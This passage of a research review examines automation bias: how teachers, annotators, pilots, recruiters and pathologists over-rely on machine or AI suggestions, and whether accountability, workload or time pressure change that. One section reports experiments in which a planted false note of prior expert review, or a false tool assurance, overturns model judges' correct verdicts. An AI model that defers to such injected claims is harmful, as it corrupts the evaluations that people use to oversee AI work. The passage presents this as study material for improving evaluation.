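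When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.59 points if they thought the algorithm had. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and puts the difference at 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too lenient, the distances were about 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the algorithm, which isn't a statistically significant difference. But the 95% interval runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair grade with the algorithm to 0.41 points farther away, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions.

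Whatever the stated source of the suggested grade, the teachers corrected only part of a three-point error that they could have found by counting. Anchoring, the pull of a first number on later estimates, may explain some of the remaining error, and it can occur without a machine. Ordinary disagreement may explain some too, since a teacher might not weigh all five answers equally. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the study can't separate the two. It does isolate the effect of believing that a machine gave the grade, which is fairly small.

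It still helps explain why people follow wrong suggestions. The evidence against the 5 was on the screen and took seconds to use, so failing to look is a weaker explanation here than in the simulator. At least some of these teachers probably saw the marked answers and gave them too little weight.

Goulas and colleagues' account of the psychology is less convincing. They report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor, because they use it to attribute most of the harsh-grade effect to the algorithm's higher perceived ability. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings could be justifications for grades they had already given. It does seem clear that a low opinion of the algorithm didn't protect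 teachers from its influence. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that Megalokonomou told PsyPost, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

This doesn't contradict the finding that sceptical workers caught more errors in the emissions tables, because Beck and colleagues compared individual workers, whereas Megalokonomou was describing the teachers' average view. Among the Greek teachers, the algorithm label had the largest effect on those who called themselves confident with technology, though the differences between subgroups were uncertain.

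### Twenty minutes of research

Most wrong answers are harder to detect than a wrong grade shown beside a marked list. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people judging answers outside their own knowledge. They gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation of Lojban, an artificial language.

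For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how probable they thought each answer was. They then read an answer written by GPT-4, with a warning that such answers were right most of the time but not always, and moved the slider again. Finally, they spent about twenty minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and estimated the probabilities again. Half of the participants also received six suggestions for what to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

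Participants began close to even odds. By the end, those without the research suggestions answered 74% of the questions correctly and those with them 73%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 answered 75% correctly. A participant who did no research and always copied its answer would have scored at least as well as the average participant did after about sixteen hours of research.

Participants rated their confidence in GPT-4's answers higher after their research than before it, even for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong. One participant, who found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

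Some rise in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. Suppose a researcher would find a contradiction for 30 in every 100 wrong answers and for none of the right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, finding no contradiction should raise her confidence in its answer to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. But her confidence in the 30 wrong answers she catches should drop to zero, so her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. They seem to have treated the lack of a contradiction as much stronger evidence than it was.

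Their research did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise for wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. The research suggestions can't have helped much, since a system that has misunderstood a question is poorly placed to identify its mistake. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

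The same team found a similar result in an earlier experiment, in which 192 people each answered four hard questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people with its help were right 69% of the time. People who also read arguments the model had written for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly below the model alone.

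These results are in tension with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts. On the test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter (4.5 turns) than those that ended in a wrong one (5.6 turns). They suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy can do better than the person or the model alone without requiring anyone to notice when the model is wrong.

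Recchia and colleagues tested simple kinds of assistance on people without expertise, and no group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Such people might have been no better informed after twenty minutes of research on their own. The study is still a warning that access to an independent source may not be enough to catch a wrong answer. The simulator's students could detect a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, whereas Recchia's participants searched the web after reading a plausible answer, and what they found seldom settled the question.

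### Labels without an answer key

All of these experiments used tasks with a known right answer. Many rating tasks don't have one, because careful people can reasonably disagree. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggestions on such tasks and, unlike the other teams, included a group that worked unaided.

In one study, 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and ticked the themes that applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by Meta's Llama model, either listed under the excerpt or highlighted in the answer form. A control group saw no suggestions.

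The suggestions saved no time. In the New York material, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions mostly felt more confident and believed they understood the community better. They also adopted many of the suggested labels, which significantly changed the distribution of labels.

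Because there was a control group, the suggestions must have caused that change, but it was not necessarily for the worse. In a task with several acceptable answers, a suggestion may help an annotator notice a theme she would have overlooked. The harm is clearer when developers use the labels to evaluate models. Schroeder and colleagues found that measured performance rose significantly when the models were scored against labels that people had produced with the models' help, because those labels had moved towards the models' answers.

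In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) objects to showing people the machine's answer before they form their own opinion, arguing that they anchor on it and that the errors compound when developers use the corrected labels to train or calibrate a model that rates text. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong.

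People who rate before they see the AI's suggestion aren't anchored by it, but they do the whole job without help. Dietz instead proposes that experts list the information an answer should contain and that a model search each answer for it. The list would also prompt reviewers to check for missing content.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI applications, has a smaller remedy. Reviewers see a model's suggested label, but they must choose from the full set of options instead of simply approving or rejecting the suggestion. Disagreeing then takes about as much effort as agreeing, which removes the imbalance that made Beck and colleagues' workers reluctant to reject a figure. Reviewers still see the suggestion before they choose, so any anchoring would remain.

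### When the rater is also a model

Developers now give much of this checking to other models, which often receive a prior verdict too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four model judges on work done by AI agents. The judges could run code and inspect files. The researchers added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given without the note. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. For the two judges made by Anthropic, in 67% to 75% of these reversals the judge gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then gave the verdict in the note. A panel of three models, including one of the two judges, classified the reversals. The teachers' results hint that they failed in the same way, since they had the marked answers in front of them.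 On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note also made judges fail good work more readily than it made them pass bad work. The teachers, too, deferred more to the machine only when its grade was too low.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found the opposite asymmetry. They asked models to look for security flaws in code and added notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary check lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, whereas a false alarm never significantly lowered accuracy. This may be because Liu and Gao's false alarms named the supposedly missing check, so the models could look for it and find it, while Brown and colleagues' note gave only a verdict. Having a model check each of the tool's claims in a separate step before judging the code recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances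 for one model, and a smaller, non-significant amount for another. Recchia's participants had no such separate step, because they already knew the machine's answer when they did their research.

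## Does making raters accountable reduce their errors?

People who share a task with a machine may feel less accountable for the result. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids, especially military ones, could weaken their users' sense of moral agency and responsibility. Consistent with this, students in Skitka's first simulator experiment who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors. One remedy is to restore responsibility by telling people beforehand that they will have to justify what they did.

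*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews earlier psychological evidence that accountability improves judgement in tasks that involved no machine. People who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to the information they received first and processed information more thoroughly and self-critically. If the same holds for raters, those who are accountable should rely less on a suggested verdict they see before reading the text.

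### Accountability in the simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested the effect of accountability on students in a flight simulator. They held some students accountable for overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for how well they tracked a moving target, and some for how fast they responded. A comparison group was not held accountable for any of these. Students accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy had a lower rate of automation errors. According to the summary by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*, accountable students also checked the aid's recommendations more.

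The narrower goals probably failed to help because they gave students no reason to look at the gauges. A student who is held accountable for her tracking will watch the target. Likewise, a company that audits its raters on how many texts they rate shouldn't expect the audits to make them miss fewer faults.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to a combination of overlooking information and believing that the aid's judgement was better than one's own. Accountability for accuracy should help with lapses and overlooked information, since both come from not looking. It is less clear that it should help when people trust the aid's judgement over their own. Someone who thinks the machine is more accurate than she is, and who will have to answer for her accuracy, has a good reason to follow its recommendation.

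In Skitka's simulator, the students had little reason to believe that the aid knew better than they did, because they knew that the gauges were more reliable than the aid. A rater judging a model's answer on contract law may think, perhaps correctly, that the model knows more law than she does. Accountability could then make her defer to the model more.

### Pilots who felt accountable

The result for professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots on simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", where computer screens replace most of the dials. The flights included events in which the pilots could make omission and commission errors. The researchers varied how accountable they made the pilots, but this had no significant effect on performance. In a further analysis of the data, pilots who said they felt accountable for their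 performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often against other cues and made fewer errors than pilots who didn't.

Pilots who feel accountable could make fewer errors even if accountability had no effect, so this pattern does not show that accountability works when people feel it. Suppose that twenty pilots take part and ten of them are careful by habit. The careful pilots make one error each and the others make three, whatever anyone tells them. The researchers make half of each kind accountable, so the accountable and non-accountable groups both average two errors and the instruction shows no effect. Afterwards, the careful pilots say they felt accountable and the others say they didn't. Pilots who felt accountable then average one error and the rest average three, but the whole difference comes from habits they already had.

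The feeling of accountability could also result from the behaviour. A pilot who has just cross-checked every instruction has more reason to describe herself as answerable for how she used the automation than one who relied on the computer without checking. The researchers also made this comparison after the planned one gave a null result, so it deserves less confidence than a prediction would.

The null result also leaves open whether feeling accountable prevents errors. Airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers, so a researcher's instruction may have added little. If it made only one pilot in ten feel more accountable, and feeling accountable prevented two errors, the two groups would differ by 0.2 errors on average, which a simulator study would almost certainly miss. So the feeling may prevent errors although the instruction rarely produces it,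 or it may only be a sign of a careful pilot. An employer of raters would look for a stronger way to make them accountable in the first case, but would do better to recruit careful people in the second.

Some early claims for accountability have this weakness too. Mosier and colleagues reported in 1996 that students and commercial pilots who "perceived themselves as accountable" verified the automation more and made fewer errors. A companion paper by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, has a causal title, but its abstract also describes subjects who perceived themselves as accountable. The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from the 2000 experiment. Wilkins also cites Shah and Bliss (2017), in which accountable people monitored an automated system better.

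### Answering for the method or for the result

A person under process accountability expects to justify how she reached a decision, including what she looked at and why she believed it. Under outcome accountability, she expects to answer for whether the decision was right.

Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which process accountability improved people's performance and outcome accountability did not. Skitka's students don't fit that pattern, because the ones who improved were accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy, which are both outcomes. The task may explain the difference. Students in the simulator knew they could get the right answer by checking a gauge, so a reason to care about the result was enough. When people don't know how to improve, holding them accountable for outcomes adds pressure but doesn't teach them a method.

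Outcome accountability can still improve performance over a longer period if people learn their results. In a ten-month tournament, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy outperformed those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Raters of model text seldom get such feedback, since nobody may ever determine whether a summary they approved was complete.

Under process accountability, a rater would have to be ready to show which passage of the source she compared with which sentence of the summary. This directly encourages checking, and it might also be one of the few ways to reduce omission errors, because she can't show that a summary is complete without having read the source. However, she might write a justification for a verdict she reached without checking, which is easy when the summary already sounds reasonable.

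Accountability could increase commission errors if raters can justify a judgment by citing a machine's verdict. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe officials who adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, and critics who fear that officials will over-rely on the advice because they expect punishment for departing from it. Similarly, a rater who wrongly overrules a second system has to explain the decision, whereas one who wrongly agrees with it can cite its verdict. To prevent this, reviewers would have to ask raters to explain their agreements with the system as well as their disagreements.

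A different problem with outcome accountability is that raters learn to do whatever the outcome measure rewards. Suppose an auditor scores a rater on the accuracy of 100 verdicts, and four of the outputs are faulty. A rater who accepts everything unread scores 96. A careful rater who catches three of the four faulty outputs but rejects five sound ones scores 94. An audit that counted only missed faults would instead reward rejecting everything. To reward checking, the audit has to report undercorrection and overcorrection separately.

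The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Wilkins reports that a review by Lerner and Tetlock found accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know what audience they would face. People who know what an audience wants to hear can say it. Raters often work for the company that built the model, or for its contractor, and they may guess that the company wants approval or wants them to find faults.

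*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, examines how reliance on an algorithm, compared with a human adviser, differs between two kinds of business decision. People who prepare figures for a company to report feel more pressure to justify their judgements than people who make internal operating decisions, because others will review the figures. The contrast is realistic, but reporting and operating decisions differ in more than accountability, so this comparison can't replace an experiment that changes accountability alone.

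### Telling people that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues ran such an experiment with a modern decision aid, software that ranks job applicants. European law gives applicants the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing, so in practice a person has to review the ranking. The team tested whether telling reviewers about this requirement would make their reviews more thorough.

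The 93 participants, mostly psychology students in Graz, played recruiters. For each of two vacancies, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard presented as an assessment of how well each one suited the job. The researchers had planted three errors per vacancy. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages about individual applicants, and the software recorded every click.

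All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the dashboard's assessment was essential. Another read that the law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
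|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first vacancy | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Interview transcripts opened, second vacancy | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second vacancy | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first vacancy | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second vacancy | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The responsible group didn't check significantly more than the comparison group on any measure. The warned group checked significantly more on a few, including the three checking measures in the table. Neither instruction significantly changed how many suitable applicants people chose.

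For the second vacancy, the warned group's only significant increases in checking were on the interview transcripts, which recorded applicants' answers to a chatbot's personality questions and didn't reveal the planted errors. Time and clicks on the individual applicants' pages correlated with better choices, while those on the transcripts mostly didn't. A warning can make people check more without helping them find the right material. A rater who rereads a summary when the fault is visible only in the source has the same problem.

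Taken at face value, the experiment contradicts the 2000 result, because accountability changed neither checking nor decisions. But with only about 30 people in each group, a comparison between two groups had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the size the team had planned for. The responsible group opened 2.15 more detailed pages for the first vacancy than the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. The warning's effect, 6.9 extra pages, falls inside that interval, so the data don't establish that the warning worked better than responsibility. Participants also chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement.

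Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the null result. One is that accountability helps when it concerns the process and not the outcome. This fits their instruction poorly, because the responsible group expected questions about the reasoning behind their choices, which is closer to process accountability. The better explanation is that responsibility is hard to manipulate in experiments, as Skitka and colleagues had found, because participants expect an evaluation anyway. Students who take part for course credit in a university computer room may all feel somewhat accountable, whatever instructions they receive.

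The responsible group agreed more strongly than the comparison group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the law (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the click records show no significant increase in checking. People can therefore report that responsibility made them check when they checked about as much as anyone else. This is another reason to be cautious about the pilots who said they felt accountable.

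In an experiment by Wilkins, forty people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in both players' scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, appears to describe the same experiment, and its title indicates that accountable players shared more.

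The game measured how much people shared with a partner, not whether they checked it. Sharing more might even reflect more trust in the partner, so the game provides little evidence about errors. The comparison group expected neither an interview nor any record of what they did, so the extra sharing could come from being observed rather than from having to give reasons. But the experiment is relevant to raters, many of whom work alone and online. Wilkins points out that in earlier studies a researcher was in the room as an authority figure. Here, accountability changed behaviour without such a person, which suggests that a remote rater might also respond to the prospect of an interview.

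### The experiment that is missing for text

No known experiment has varied accountability while people rated or reviewed a language model's text, so this moderator is untested for text by the standard set at the beginning. Beck and colleagues' accuracy bonus made no meaningful difference, but it didn't require anyone to justify a verdict. Doctors who edit a drafted note usually sign it, so they are accountable in practice, but a hospital where every doctor signs has no non-signers to compare them with.

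Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could use the paired clinical notes in Fox and colleagues' benchmark and randomly assign raters to four groups. Each rater would see one note from each pair, sometimes the sound one and sometimes the flawed one, and could open the consultation transcript.

| Group | What raters learn before they start |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Researchers will analyse all the verdicts together |
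| Named review | The rater's name will appear beside each verdict for the next reader to see |
| Process | A reviewer will pick some verdicts, including approvals, and ask the rater which parts of the transcript support them |
| Outcome | An auditor will count the faults she missed and the sound notes she rejected, and tell her both numbers |

Separating named review from the other two matters because named review is the easiest to introduce and may have no more effect than the dashboard's notice about legal responsibility did.

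To distinguish automation bias from careless reading, the researchers could tell each rater that a model wrote half of her notes and a doctor wrote the rest, assigning these labels at random. An equal drop in errors under both labels would mean that accountability made raters read more carefully in general, while a larger drop under the model label would mean that it made them rely less on the model. The researchers should count misses separately for missing and altered facts. They should also have the software record when raters open the transcript, because the dashboard study showed that people's accounts of their own checking can differ greatly from the record.

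The number of raters depends on how much they differ from one another. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (SD ÷ difference)²

raters, where SD is the standard deviation of individual miss rates. If miss rates vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a guess, detecting a drop of ten points takes about 98 raters per group, or roughly 400 in all. Finding that the drop is larger under one label than the other would probably take more.

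Earlier results suggest that accountability would help most with faults that raters could find by checking, such as a dose that differs from the transcript. It should help little when raters check but can't recognize the fault, as with the workers who missed figures that broke the reporting rules. More effort doesn't always make raters more doubtful, either. Recchia and colleagues' participants did research that made them more confident in wrong answers. Process accountability has a better chance of helping raters notice missing facts than an auditor's count, which gives them a reason to care about gaps in a note but doesn't make them check the transcript.

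An hour-long experiment could still not show whether any benefit persists. Wilkins notes that most accountability experiments appear to have been short and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A rater who has justified twenty verdicts to a reviewer without an objection may come to treat the interview as a formality, much as people learn to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

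## Do workload and time pressure make raters miss more?

Even a rater who expects to defend her verdicts needs time and attention to check the text. Researchers have long suspected that automation bias grows when people are short of either, but they use "workload" for three different demands. A person may have several tasks at once, like a pilot who steers the aircraft while watching the fuel. Her task may be difficult in itself, because there is a lot to check or the evidence is hard to interpret. Or she may have too little time.

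A doctor who edits drafted replies between appointments faces distraction, difficult checking and time pressure, and each calls for a different remedy. If other tasks distract her, she needs an hour without interruptions. If the drafts are hard to check, that hour may not help, and she needs shorter drafts or better access to the record. If she is short of time, her hospital has to send her fewer drafts.

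### Competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment that helped establish this, people missed many failures of an automated monitor when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but few when monitoring was their only job. The students in Skitka's experiment also had to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched for events. When a machine does one of several jobs well, it is reasonable for people to focus on the others.

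People also make automation errors when they have only one job. In the simple, uninterrupted cases, Lyell's medical students only had to prescribe, but wrong alerts still made them miss many more dangerous medicines. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation had no effect on the bias. This is consistent with the cockpit result, because setting a prescription aside to do a calculation is less demanding than steering and monitoring at the same time.

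The effort of checking may explain why the students made errors even without a second task. A pilot checks an instruction by glancing at a gauge, whereas a student had to open a drug reference and read it. That much effort gives people a reason to skip the check even when they have no other task. Rating a summary is more like prescribing in this respect, since the rater has to read the source.

No known experiment has given people a second task while they checked a model's text. This gap matters most for doctors and programmers, who check text in the middle of other work, and less for paid raters, who usually do nothing else while they rate.

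### More medicines to check, but no more errors

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera returned to the prescribing experiment in a 2018 paper on cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. If overload caused automation bias, the students who made errors should have been under the heaviest load. Every student had worked through both simple cases and complex ones, which had more medicines, and the students found the complex cases more demanding. But those who made omission errors had experienced a significantly lower load than those who didn't, and load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who didn't.

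The researchers conclude that the students who missed a dangerous medicine had put too little effort into the task, rather than running out of capacity. The low load could also be a result of the error, because a student who misses a danger doesn't have to look it up or decide what to do about it. Neither explanation accounts for the commission errors, since accepting a false alert should also take less effort than disproving it.

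For *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), the same researchers analysed the software's log of which drug references the students had opened and for how long. Students who opened any references spent 33.6% of their time on them in simple cases and 19.5% in complex cases. But errors did not increase with complexity, which the researchers call puzzling. They suggest that even the simple cases may have been complex enough to produce the full effect.

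Another explanation is that the percentages exaggerate the drop in checking. The median simple case took 165 seconds and the median complex case 325 seconds, so students spent about 55 seconds on references in a simple case and 63 seconds in a complex one. (These estimates are very rough because the medians include cases in which students opened no reference.) Students presumably spent much of the extra time in complex cases typing in five more prescriptions. They seem to have spent about a minute on references either way, with eight medicines to check instead of three. If they used that minute on whichever medicines looked suspicious, the additional safe ones would have taken up little of it. Consistent with this, they were about as likely to open the reference for the dangerous medicine in complex cases as in simple ones.

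Students often missed the danger even after opening the reference that described it. This happened to 46% of students when the alerts were wrong and 35% when there were no alerts. Students who avoided omission errors spent a larger share of their time on references than those who made them (28.4% versus 24.7%). But the difference was small, and more time alone would probably not have helped many of the students who opened the reference and still missed the danger.

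The experiment fairly challenges the idea that harder tasks increase automation bias. It doesn't test time pressure or competing demands, and the researchers list this among its limitations. It may also understate how much difficulty affects raters of text. A student with eight medicines could scan the list for doubtful ones, but a rater checking a summary for missing content has no such list. If the source is twice as long, she has twice as much to read before she can be sure the summary is complete.

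A task can also be difficult because the fault is hard to recognise, like the broken reporting rules that most workers in Beck and colleagues' study missed. This is surely true of some faults in model text too. But such faults are hard for everyone, so missing them doesn't necessarily mean that people rely more on the AI.

### Ten seconds for each image

Experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which people short of time depended more on automation and another in which they depended less. The team also ran its own test with 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years of experience.

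Experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this by eye, which matters because some genetic tests need a sample with enough tumour in it. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working system, and the researchers didn't plant its errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

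Rosbach and colleagues treated a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. They then counted the cases in which an expert was correct alone but wrong after seeing wrong advice.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
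| Correct first judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those overturned judgements | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but the experiment was too small to rule out an increase. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about four percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

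The 7% is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all judgements made with the AI, including those where the advice was right or the expert's first judgement was wrong, so the rate must have been higher among cases where wrong advice could do harm. But nobody judged the images a second time without the AI, and since estimates of this kind vary from one occasion to the next, some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

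Rosbach and colleagues report that time pressure made the bias more severe, because the overturned judgements were further from the truth under the countdown. But each condition had 19 such judgements, which varied widely. The 8.4-point gap has a standard error of about 6, so it could well be chance.

The rise in reliance is better supported, since it compares each expert with herself. The team calculated reliance as

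reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The formula does not account for direction, so an expert who moved away from the AI, to 10%, would still score 0.25. Hurried estimates are noisier, which may explain some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54. However, the weight of the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, in a regression that does account for direction.

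Relying more on the AI under time pressure was reasonable. The experts' own estimates got worse when they had ten seconds, and the AI made up for most of that. A person who knows her judgement is hurried should give more weight to advice that is usually right, though this makes her more likely to follow the advice when it is wrong.

A time limit would probably be harder on raters of text than on pathologists. A pathologist can form a rough impression of an image in ten seconds, but a rater can't read a long source in that time, and she can't check the text against parts of the source she hasn't read. In plain rating, she also has no second opinion to fall back on, because the model has given her only the text she is rating.

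As Rosbach and colleagues point out, a countdown also differs from the pressure of a large caseload. A rater with sixty texts to review in an hour can spend ten seconds on most and five minutes on one that worries her. Her results then depend on whether the faulty texts are the ones that worry her.

### Ten minutes to write, or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied how much time people had and when they could use a language model. Their 393 online participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. Each participant had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, and either ten or thirty minutes to write an essay defending a decision. A chatbot that could answer questions about the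 documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

Essays earned points for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for faults such as fabrication.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
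| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Zhi and colleagues report that early access to the chatbot helped people who were short of time and hurt people who weren't. The overall interaction was significant, but the comparisons between individual groups were weaker. With ten minutes, the only significant differences were between the group that got the chatbot late and the two groups that had it from the start. With thirty minutes, no two groups differed significantly.

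The study measured how well people produced an answer and how well they remembered, understood and evaluated the documents, but not how well they judged a model's answer. The team saw no case in testing or pilots in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants had few if any faults to catch, and the essay scores can't show whether rushing makes people miss faults.

Participants who had the chatbot from the start made little use of the extra twenty minutes. With the added time, their essays gained an average of 0.28 arguments that didn't overlap with the chatbot's answers if they had it early, and 0.07 if they had it throughout. The gains were 1.80 and 2.10 in the two groups that began alone. People who began alone also looked at many more documents while writing when they had more time, whereas people who had the chatbot from the start looked at hardly any more. Giving raters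 more time may therefore achieve little if they spend it with the model's answer already in front of them, as Recchia's participants did during their twenty minutes of research.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers. They asked 77 people to use the chatbot to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, and measured how much of the false information ended up in the final work. People who relied on the chatbot most tended to skip the initial reading and to copy and paste often. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, asked a follow-up question and then accepted it.

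Those habits look like signs of haste, and the researchers had set time limits that participants would need the chatbot's help to meet. But everyone had the same limits, so the experiment can't show how much of the copying came from haste. Repeating it with twice as much time for half of the participants would show this, and is the most obvious way to get a first result on time pressure and false content.

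### Later in the session

Raters often judge hundreds of outputs in a row, so their performance may change even if each item is easy and they have plenty of time. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching for rare signals detected fewer of them as time went on. A rater looking for the occasional fault in mostly good text has a similar task.

The most direct evidence comes from *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), in which people judged a series of news fragments. Their accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over their first ten responses to 60.9% over responses 21 to 30, while their accuracy at telling whether an AI had written a fragment stayed at about 56%. The researchers suggest that judging content is more tiring than guessing its origin, and they call the result exploratory.

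The researchers are right to be cautious, because they pooled the responses of everyone who reached each position and some participants dropped out. If half the participants were right 80% of the time and stopped after ten fragments, while the other half were right 62% of the time and continued, pooled accuracy would fall from 71% to 62% without anyone getting tired. Analyzing each person separately could rule this out, but the researchers leave that to future work.

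In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of documents and picked the one they thought a human had written. The share who picked the control document was 45.87% in the first third of the session, 45.74% in the second and 46.03% in the last, so there was no sign of fatigue. However, these judges were close to chance throughout, and people who are nearly guessing can't get much worse. The accuracy that stayed flat in *Interrupting the Chain* was also close to chance, and it also measured how well people judged who wrote the text. Neither result shows whether people get worse at checking facts.

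Tired annotators may also stop thinking about each item and repeat the same label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. Runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 to 1.5 items in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. Agreement among the annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. The trend was clear for two annotators and weak for the third.

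Runs of identical labels can also get longer while raters remain careful. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 items long. If one label makes up 60% of the items and the others 20% each, the average is 1.8. A change in the texts could therefore produce the whole increase, although it wouldn't by itself explain the falling agreement. Run length is almost useless as a warning sign when the model is good. If 96% of the outputs are right, a rater who judges every one correctly will have runs averaging 13 identical verdicts.

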